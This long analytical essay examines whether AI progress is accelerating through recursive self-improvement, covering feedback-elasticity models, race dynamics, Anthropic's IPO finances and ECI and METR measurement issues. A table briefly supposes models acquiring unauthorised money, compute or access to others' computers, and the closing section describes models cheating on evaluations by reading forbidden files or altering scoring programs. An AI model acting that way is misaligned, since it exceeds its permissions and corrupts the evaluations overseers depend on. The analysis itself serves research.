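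Even help that keeps growing may not be self-sustaining. If the same laboratory, with effort tripling every year and no self-feedback, has a loop through AI of strength 0.5 instead of the one-off tool, the loop adds nothing at first. Progress is 1.5 times its old rate after one year, 1.8 times after two and 1.93 times after three. The speed-up levels off at 2 rather than fading, and efficiency goes from tripling to growing ninefold every year.

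For those three years, an outside observer would see AI making better AI and progress getting faster each year. But the total elasticity is only 0.5. If the laboratory stops adding people and chips once progress has levelled off, the rate of progress falls to 48% of its previous level after one year, 31% after two and 15% after five. The loop multiplied the effect of the growing inputs but could not replace them. With a total elasticity of 1.2, progress would have kept accelerating after the inputs stopped growing.

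The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds outside inputs fixed because a weak loop can produce faster growth, and even several years of acceleration, when those inputs keep growing at a steady rate. No leading laboratory is likely to freeze its staff and computing power to measure the strength of its loop, so researchers have to estimate the elasticities and calculate what would happen if one did. They also have to decide what counts as an outside input, since chips that a company buys with revenue from its models are partly a product of the loop.

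### Full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary

In 1965, Good argued that machines able to design better machines would lead directly to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues separate that ability from the explosion. They call AI research "automatable" when AI, working on its own, can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. This definition describes what AI can do at a given time, but acceleration depends on how much more it can do after each improvement.

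Ord's account of the usual model shows how AI improvement can feed on itself without accelerating. Suppose AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI systems use it. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation and holding computing power fixed gives a total elasticity of λ + s. If both are 0.4, the total is 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency takes 15% longer than the last, even though the number of AI researchers also doubles each time.

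In this fully automated case, the total exceeds 1 exactly when the returns to research exceed 1, which is why economists who study the question try so hard to estimate those returns from the historical record. Ord adds that the calculation covers only the number of AI researchers. They might also become more intelligent, so he regards the result as something like a lower bound.

Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, doubts that even returns above 1 would settle whether acceleration sustains itself. The historical figures come from research teams of ordinary size, and the usual models assume that doubling the number of researchers has the same proportional effect at any size. He imagines a robot factory that keeps adding engineers to raise its productivity. No number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because people have to find, build and test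 the changes, and some of those steps must wait for others.

According to Trammell, the outcome also depends on how fast researchers get better at dividing work up and putting the results back together. If this ability grows at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right. If it grows more slowly but still faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, full automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he objects to the usual evidence for one, and especially to the dates people derive from it.

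The condition also does not require full automation, because no term in it measures the share of the work that machines do. In the invented example with a total of 1.2, a 1% gain in capability produced 0.4% more improvements. That could happen in a laboratory where people still choose every research question, if better models raised their productivity enough.

But a laboratory with a fixed number of people might not stay above the threshold for long. If AI takes over only the coding, the rest of a researcher's work limits the speed-up. Near that limit, further gains in AI capability add almost nothing, and the loop through AI weakens towards zero. In the model, partial automation can therefore start a self-sustaining acceleration, but it lasts long only if AI keeps taking on more of the work or the human part does not hold up the rest.

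*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) extends the condition to many fields of research that help one another. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. This result assumes that software research can be completely automated, and the six-year figure depends on the calibration.

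### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches nearly the same threshold from the mathematics of stability. He asks what happens to a small extra improvement in AI research capability. If it leads to a larger improvement in the next development cycle, and that one to a larger one still, the system amplifies it. Otherwise the effect dies away. His "recursive reproduction number" is like the k of Fermi's uranium pile, with improvements in place of neutrons, and it has three components:

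- the gain, meaning how much a small rise in research capability could increase later research productivity;
- the fraction of that gain which survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system;
- the hardening of the frontier, meaning how fast further progress gets more difficult as capability rises.

The reproduction number is the gain multiplied by the surviving fraction and divided by the hardening. If it is above 1, small improvements grow from cycle to cycle.

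Burtsev describes Cunningham and colleagues' condition as closely related. In the Jones model, the hardening corresponds to 1 minus the self-feedback elasticity, and the gain that gets through corresponds to the loop through AI. With self-feedback of 0.4 and a loop of 0.8, the reproduction number is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33, and the total elasticity is 1.2. As long as self-feedback alone is below 1, both numbers always pass 1 together. Burtsev's version is therefore not independent evidence that AI development will reach a self-sustaining phase.

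More automation does not necessarily raise his surviving fraction, though. A laboratory with many human researchers can pass on most of the gain from AI if its staff check and adopt good AI-generated work efficiently, while a highly autonomous system may pass on very little if most of its output fails the tests or never gets into the next model.

Burtsev claims that AI development could cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. The arithmetic of doubling times makes this believable. Suppose that the total elasticity has just risen to 1.05 and that the latest doubling took twelve months. The next will take about 11.6 months. If the total were 0.95, it would take about 12.4. In the long run, doubling times would keep shrinking in the first case and growing in the second, but after one doubling the difference is only 25 days, far too small for measurements of AI progress to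 detect.

The delay between an improvement and its effect on later research makes the change even harder to see. Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year in his main scenarios. With that delay and a reproduction number of 1.33, the effect of a small extra improvement takes at least about 1.2 years to double, however much money and labour go into the research. Only a shorter delay or a higher reproduction number would allow it to double faster.

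In the basic version of Burtsev's model, more effort and computing power speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because both the gains and the growing difficulty arrive sooner. The speed of progress therefore doesn't show whether the reproduction number is above the threshold. Burtsev notes that extra compute could also shorten the cycle or allow more of the gain to carry through, which would change the feedback itself.

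Burtsev illustrates these points with simulations in which AI approaches a fixed limit on what the current approach to research can achieve. Without feedback, AI gets halfway there after 24 years. In a scenario where the reproduction number never reaches 1, feedback still gets AI halfway 2.7 years sooner and four-fifths of the way about 22 years sooner. In another, the number rises modestly above 1, so improvement amplifies itself for a time, but this ends well before the halfway point, the most obvious milestone. AI still gets halfway after only 12.9 years. These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the rate of hardening for illustration. He says that no direct estimates of either exist yet.

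The claim is also hard to test because people can cross the threshold without noticing. Someone who believes that AI has entered the loop can answer every flat graph by saying that the acceleration isn't visible yet. Burtsev proposes measuring the components instead: how much research productivity rises when AI improves, how much of that gain reaches the next system, how long that takes, and how fast the remaining problems are getting harder. Those measurements could show that the number is below 1, which a graph of past progress cannot do on its own.

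Measurements would also have to cover more than one company. Laboratories copy published ideas, hire each other's staff and use the same tools, so an improvement at one can help another. Suppose that two similar laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and that each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration by itself, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. An auditor who measured only the feedback inside each company would miss this.

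## Telling commercial pressure apart from AI feedback

AI companies speed each other up even when they share nothing. If one raises more money, hires more researchers or releases a model early, its rivals have a reason to do the same. AI then improves faster whether or not AI systems help with the research, so nobody could tell from a graph of rising capability whether they helped.

### How competition speeds up AI by itself

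In the simplest version of the Jones model, improvements rise one-for-one with research effort, and past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones. If two companies double their research effort every year, algorithmic efficiency also doubles every year. If worry about each other then leads them to triple their effort every year instead, the annual pace of progress climbs from twofold to about 2.5-fold after one year, 2.8-fold after two and 2.9-fold after three. An outside observer would see three years of acceleration, although no AI had done any research. Progress would then settle at about threefold a year, and it would slow down if the companies stopped adding people and chips.

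Real inputs have grown about this fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Competition can also change when progress becomes visible. If a company cuts its testing before each release from six months to two, its models come out four months earlier than they otherwise would. This looks like a burst of progress, but it is a one-time shift in release dates.

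An unusually large training run has a similar effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that looked well ahead of trend on the company's own capability index. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. If its training compute grew in proportion, Anthropic fit about a year's normal compute growth into one step, which it couldn't repeat every few months. Todd thought a larger training run or a fluke was a more plausible explanation than a sudden jump in AI's contribution to the research.

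### The race model

A company in a race can also save time by skipping precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far rational teams would go. Their model has the following parts:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
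- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
- A team's own success is worth 1 to it. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between them. With an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

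Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, it is a little more likely to win, but disaster is also a little more likely if it does. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance, which happens when the safety level equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams (or 1, if that is lower). With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, the safety level is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster.

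Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
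| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Surprisingly, development is safest when the teams' capabilities are unknown. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second-place team. The leader cuts its precautions if a rival is close, but has no need to if it is far ahead. AI companies publish test scores for nearly every new model, so their situation is probably closer to the public case.

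No AI does any research in this model, so a race can be dangerous without AI feedback. But the model gives only the odds of disaster, not its timing, so we can't use it to estimate how much competition speeds AI up. It also assumes that one team wins for good, whereas Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI's revenue after years of being much smaller, and the competition continues.

### What the companies earn and spend

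Anthropic's accounts are the most useful public record of how money flows through a frontier laboratory, because the company had to publish them before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026):

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
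| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All spending on compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimated minimum) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In early 2025 Anthropic's revenue would have paid for only half of its compute, so investors had to cover the rest. A year later its revenue was 1.8 times its compute bill. About two-thirds of that bill went to training, research and internal use, so by then customers could have been paying for much of the work on new models.

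Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed since. The company took in $4.7 billion from January to March 2026 and $11.6 billion in the next three months, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Third-quarter revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). At that quarterly rate, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slowdown partly on models that compared poorly with OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again.

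Todd found that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, the total grows faster even if neither company speeds up. Some of Anthropic's growth also came from taking market share, which it can't keep doing at the same rate.

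Capital spending is growing more slowly than revenue but from a much higher base. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to the Financial Times's count after first-quarter results. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of computing capacity. The five largest contracts together would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, while Anthropic brings in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace.

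Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. All the companies draw on this supply, so most of them can't increase their compute much faster than that for long.

### When revenue is part of the loop

The commercial and research-feedback explanations overlap because companies use revenue from better models to buy the chips for the next ones. This loop would work even if AI did no research and customers used it only to draft letters.

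When capital and data can grow with revenue, Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to three terms, whose sum must exceed 1:

1. The research loop. This is the loop through AI from the basic condition, divided by 1 minus the self-feedback.
2. The revenue loop through training. This is the response of revenue to capability, multiplied by the combined response of capability to training compute and to data.
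3. The revenue loop through research. Revenue pays for experimental compute and for running AI models as research assistants, both of which help the company find better algorithms. Those raise capability, and so revenue.

For a single company, this assumes that 1% more revenue leads to 1% more growth in chips and data, and that the company can buy more chips without driving up their price. If revenue doesn't depend on capability, the last two terms are zero and only the research loop is left.

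This version no longer treats a company's chips as an outside input, so AI progress could sustain itself commercially even if AI contributed nothing to research. Someone who attributes progress only to companies chasing money may therefore be describing a runaway process without realizing it.

Anthropic's chips and research are hard to separate from its sales. Tom's Hardware reports that the company runs its compute as one shared pool and says its customers want more than it has. A chip that is serving a customer isn't running an experiment, so revenue and research compete for chips in the short run. They support each other only after the company has spent the revenue on new chips. It orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, while a better algorithm can go into the next model much sooner.

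Commercial pressure may be why companies build the research loop, so it is odd to treat the two as alternative explanations for AI improvement. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's IPO filing, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" of recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

### A rough estimate of the revenue loop

Two published figures allow a very rough estimate of how strong the revenue loop through training is. The calculation below is simple arithmetic on those figures, not a published result. Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating the full condition to future work.

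Both figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure that combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. In August 2026, AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that capability rises with training compute to the power of about 6.5, on a scale where each ECI point multiplies capability by about 2.7, so ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points.

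Ten times the compute adds 15 points, 15 points bring in ten times the revenue, and ten times the revenue pays for ten times the compute. The response of revenue to capability is about 0.15 (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 15). Multiplying this by 6.5, the response of capability to compute, gives about 1.0, the boundary at which growth neither accelerates nor fades.

I would not put much weight on that 1.0, because the calculation leaves out several things that could easily move it.

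**Adoption may have grown anyway.** Companies were learning to use AI while the models improved. If revenue would have doubled without better models in the time the ECI took to rise those 15 points, capability accounts for only a fivefold rise, and the loop's strength falls to 0.7. Changes in market share also affect the estimate. If the ECI rises by 15 points in a year, revenue growth of three- to fourfold a year, like OpenAI's, gives a strength of only 0.5 to 0.6, and Anthropic's third-quarter pace gives about 0.67.

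**Investor money.** Cunningham and colleagues point out that most laboratory spending depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Companies can therefore buy chips long before customers have paid for them, but investors can also lose confidence while revenue is still rising. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its IPO, by Mowshowitz's account, and the offering raised another $81.3 billion. Israel National News reports that the company also sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Google, Nvidia and Amazon. Some of the firms that sell Anthropic chips and cloud capacity are therefore helping to fund those purchases.

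One company can spend ten times as much on chips and get nearly ten times the compute, but if every company tries this, the limited supply pushes prices up. Todd reports that the price of renting AI chips had historically fallen about 30% a year, then rose 30% in the four months before he wrote. He treats rising prices as a possible sign that AI is making each chip more valuable, but companies bidding against each other would also raise prices, even without an improvement in AI.

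The size of the economy limits how many more times Anthropic can multiply its revenue by ten. Three more times would take it from $68 billion a year to $68 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

The other two terms raise the total. If the returns to research are 1 and compute makes up half of research spending, the revenue loop through research adds about 0.5 on the same figures. Any help from AI in research adds more.

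The estimate suggests that the commercial loop is strong enough to matter, perhaps half the threshold or more, but it doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself. Anyone who credits all of AI's growth to AI research is probably leaving out a large commercial contribution.

### Does talk of runaway improvement serve valuations?

The simplest objection to claims of runaway AI improvement is that the people making them are selling shares in the companies involved. Investors should be willing to pay more for a company if they believe it is about to automate its own research.

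Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Two days earlier, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) had called the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom", with the stress on "boom". Salvaggio discussed the planned IPO alongside METR's new assessment of Anthropic, which credited AI with most of a recent speed-up at the company. He noted that Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors.

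People with a financial interest in AI don't all make the same claim, though. Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, but *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that he said "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of recursive self-improvement.

Optimistic predictions can also help make themselves true. If a company persuades investors that its models will improve quickly, it can raise more money, buy more chips and improve its models faster. That progress would be real even though the predictions also helped the company's valuation, but it would be evidence for the revenue loop rather than the research loop.

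Anthropic's IPO filing gives mixed evidence. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School describes the company as asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Companies have to disclose risks to investors and have a legal reason to disclose too many, which weakens a sceptic's case for reading the warning as a boast. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the company didn't expect fear of its models to help sell shares, though it may well have expected the promise of self-improvement to do so.

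#### The reply from outside measurement

One reply is that people outside the companies have measured the progress. This reply works well for test scores, which outsiders can often check, and for revenue, which comes from customers. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game.

It works less well for the claim that AI is causing the progress. Most of the evidence for that is inside the companies, which choose what to show. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. That may be true, but an outsider can't check it. Revenue isn't evidence for the claim either, because customers would pay for a better model however the company had made it.

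Salvaggio's best argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Companies train models heavily on tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and many tests consist of such tasks. High scores, even when measured honestly, may therefore be weak evidence of how well models do the parts of research that no program can mark.

#### The reply from calls for a slowdown

The other reply, which I find weaker than it sounds, is that a company which only wanted money wouldn't ask its industry to slow down, as Amodei did in September 2026. A slowdown that binds everyone hurts each company much less than stopping alone, and it helps protect whoever is ahead. According to Mowshowitz, the filing commits Anthropic to accept outside evaluators but leaves any further slowdown to the industry as a whole.

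On the day of the IPO, Amodei went further and promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Such a promise is easy to keep until it means losing customers, so a company that stopped training while its rivals carried on would give much better evidence that it believed its own warnings.

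A company's call for a joint slowdown reveals little about its motives. In the race model, every team would be better off if they all took more care, but none gains by doing so alone, so a sincere company and a cynical one could both ask for an agreement. Even a sincere company's leaders may be wrong about how strong the research loop is.

### What each reading predicts

Asking what would happen if one input changed and the others stayed the same is a better way to decide between the two explanations than looking at motives. Almost any statement a company might make is compatible with both explanations.

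Withdrawing AI help from researchers would be the most informative test. If competition and money explain the speed-up, progress should hardly change, because the companies would still have the same staff, chips and budgets. If AI feedback explains it, algorithmic progress should slow almost at once. A company could try this on a small scale by withholding its AI tools from randomly chosen teams.

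We would learn less from a stall in spending, because progress would slow whether there was no research loop or one too weak to sustain itself. The slowdown might also take a year or more to appear, since suppliers would still be delivering chips companies had already ordered. A freeze on compute would be a better test of whether the loop can sustain itself, because better algorithms would then be the main source of progress. But even a strong loop might stall if researchers ran short of compute for experiments.

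An agreement among rivals would mainly test whether they are driven by fear of falling behind. The result would depend on what they agreed to stop. The table also includes the literal reading, in which AI systems themselves seek to become more capable.

| What changes | Competition and money explain the speed-up | AI research feedback explains it | AI systems seek capability themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
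| Spending stops growing | Progress slows once the chips already on order have arrived. | A weak loop slows too. A self-sustaining one keeps accelerating for a time. | Models look for money or computing power that nobody gave them. |
| Compute is frozen | Progress slows sharply. Companies bid up the price of chips and compete harder for researchers. | Algorithms keep improving on the same chips, and faster and faster if the loop sustains itself. | Models try to get access to other people's computers. |
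| Researchers lose AI help | Little changes. | Algorithmic progress soon falls to what people can manage alone. | Models try to influence research or training without being asked. |
| Rivals agree to stop, and do | Companies lose their main reason to hurry, and progress slows. | Progress slows if the agreement covers AI-assisted research. If it covers only large training runs, the loop can continue inside each company. | Models that are still running keep trying to become more capable. |

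## Checking whether AI progress has sped up

Competition and research feedback can only explain a speed-up in AI progress if there has been one. Two public records, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons, go back far enough to check. Progress on both sped up in 2024. The ECI then rose at a nearly constant rate until September 2026. METR's tasks became too easy for the best models, so they can't show whether progress sped up further.

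### How Epoch AI builds its index

Most AI tests are useful only for a short time. At first every model fails, and a year or two later the best models get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows this rule:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

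Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100% and passes 50% where capability equals difficulty. Each model has one capability, and each test has one difficulty and one slope, which sets how sharply scores rise. A computer finds the values that best match 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models can be compared even if they were never scored on the same test, provided that other models' scores link their tests.

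Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180 would score 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Capability rises by ten points each time, but the last step adds only 7 percentage points to the score. Someone who looked only at this test would think progress had slowed.

The scale has no natural unit, because stretching or shifting it leaves every predicted score the same. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Under Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into time horizons, a gain of 15 points corresponds to tasks about ten times as long. ECI points are therefore roughly logarithmic in task length. A straight line on the ECI means that task length is growing by a steady percentage, and acceleration would bend the line upwards.

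A single number can't describe everything a model does. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, the index draws on tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic work, in which a model takes many steps by itself. Claude models did better on a coding test than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted, and worse on a test that involved images. A different mix of tests would therefore give a somewhat different trend.

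### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress changed across the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared a single straight line with two lines joined at a bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. In the best fit, the bend fell on 8 April 2024, and progress rose from 8.3 points a year before it to 15.5 after. The rate increased by a factor of 1.85, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1.

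A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch penalised it for its extra flexibility. The bent line was still favoured, by odds of 13.5 to 1 under one standard penalty and 5.7 to 1 under another. This is good but not overwhelming evidence. Ho and colleagues used a similar method and found a speed-up of 1.95 times. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

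Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers stronger support. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024 and brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

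On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best. Models get five attempts to write working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained models for these conditions, but it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a bend reliably.

The jump explains why the best-fitting bend falls in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch's two lines had to meet, so they could not reproduce a sudden jump, and an earlier bend was the closest fit. In Epoch's later, separate trends, the reasoning line starts almost five points above the other. If extended backwards, it would meet the other line in early February 2024. There is therefore no reason to look for an event in April 2024 that caused the speed-up.

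Progress on the ECI has been steady since the jump. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that reasoning models' scores rose linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 in the earlier trend. Later that month it scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, slightly above the trend line's prediction of about 165 but within its 90% interval of 162 to 171. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra, the index rose at about 16 points a year.

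Epoch could not choose one curve, because several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted individual measures well. But progress has followed a nearly straight line since late 2024, which is better evidence for a single change of pace than for continuous acceleration.

### One series, three verdicts

Whether a speed-up appears can depend on the baseline. The table compares one recent period with three earlier ones, using Epoch's September 2026 scores. Each rate is a simple average between the first and last model in the period. Over the recent period, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI rose at 14.9 points a year.

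| Baseline | Points a year in the baseline | Verdict on the recent period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 3.0 | Five times as fast |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 (September 2024 to August 2025) | 14.8 | No change |
| o1 to GPT-5 (December 2024 to August 2025) | 11.5 | 30% faster |

The last two baselines start only three months apart. The apparent 30% speed-up comes from starting with o1, which was so far above the trend line that the months after it look slow. Starting with GPT-4 has a larger effect of the same kind, because no model beat it by much for over a year. A claim that "AI progress has doubled" therefore means little without the dates of both periods. A fitted line depends less on single models than these averages do, but it still depends on where it starts.

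### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon has units that are easier to understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR finds it in four steps:

1. Software engineers attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
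2. Each model attempts the same tasks several times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For example, suppose the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds on a one-hour task. Its odds are 2 to 1 on a half-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a 15-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended. It also does not measure how long the model takes to do a task.

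The tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. These are its doubling times for the 50% horizon, with the yearly growth that each implies:

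| Models included since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three rates describe the same record but lead to very different forecasts. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 13 hours in two years at the slowest rate and about 295 hours at the fastest. The 89-day figure is based on the shortest period, so a few unusual models can change it the most.

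In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The correction has little effect on the estimated doubling time. If the last model in a two-year series lost the full 20% and the first lost nothing, an 89-day doubling time would become about 93 days. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon.

Whether a new model is above trend can also depend on the required success rate. Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above trend at 50% (a horizon of about 14 hours before METR's correction), but on trend or slightly below at 80% (about one hour). METR says the two trends are very similar overall. Some readers of the online essay *METR Time Horizons* disagreed and thought growth in the 80% horizon had already slowed after OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

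### Why METR's record runs out

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that are long enough. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including some that the model usually fails. Its longest task takes a person about 30 hours. In May 2026, METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

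Estimates were imprecise even below that limit. METR's earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. Some task lengths are uncertain too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 162 tasks in the suite, excluding 66 that take under a minute. Human completion times are available for only 96 of the 162, and researchers estimated the rest.

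Work published in October 2026 re-analysed METR's record without extending it. METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). *The Customer Is the Builder* refitted the trend but followed METR's rule and left out every model with a horizon above 16 hours. Excluding these models is sensible, since a trend shouldn't depend on unreliable estimates, but they are the ones that would show a recent acceleration.

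### Errors that create or hide a speed-up

Several common errors push the result in a predictable direction:

| Problem | Why it misleads | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests become too easy | The best models all score near the maximum. | Hides a speed-up |
| Several strong models come out close together | Ordinary luck, or one unusually large training run, looks like a new trend. | Exaggerates a speed-up |
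| Companies release models more often | The same progress arrives in more steps, and each counts as a new record. | Exaggerates a speed-up |
| Companies train for what the tests measure | Scores improve faster than other abilities. | Exaggerates a general speed-up |
| Testers replace the tasks | Old and new models may gain or lose by different amounts. | Either |
| Equal steps on the scale mean different things | The same gain in ability produces a large rise in one place and a small one in another. | Either |

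METR's own revision shows how much new tasks can change the measured doubling time. On the old tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes, a doubling time of 187 days. On the new tasks and testing software, the same two models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, a doubling time of 148 days. METR (2026) noted that the doubling time for the full record stayed at 196 days, partly because it kept the old values for its three earliest models.

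Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are generally harder for AI, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the 2024 speed-up could have come from measuring progress by task length. However, when Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly, the result matched METR's published trend almost exactly, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

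Cheating is harder to correct for. A model may find the answer in a file it was not supposed to read, or change the program that scores it. Suppose it succeeds on half of its four-hour tasks, but cheats in a fifth of those successes. If the testers count cheating as failure, its success rate drops to 40%. If its odds of success halve each time task length doubles, its horizon drops from 4 hours to 2 hours 40 minutes, a loss of about seven weeks of progress at the 89-day pace.

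Counting cheating as success exaggerates progress if newer models cheat more often, while counting it as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Testers therefore need to apply one rule to every model and report how much the result changes under the other rule.

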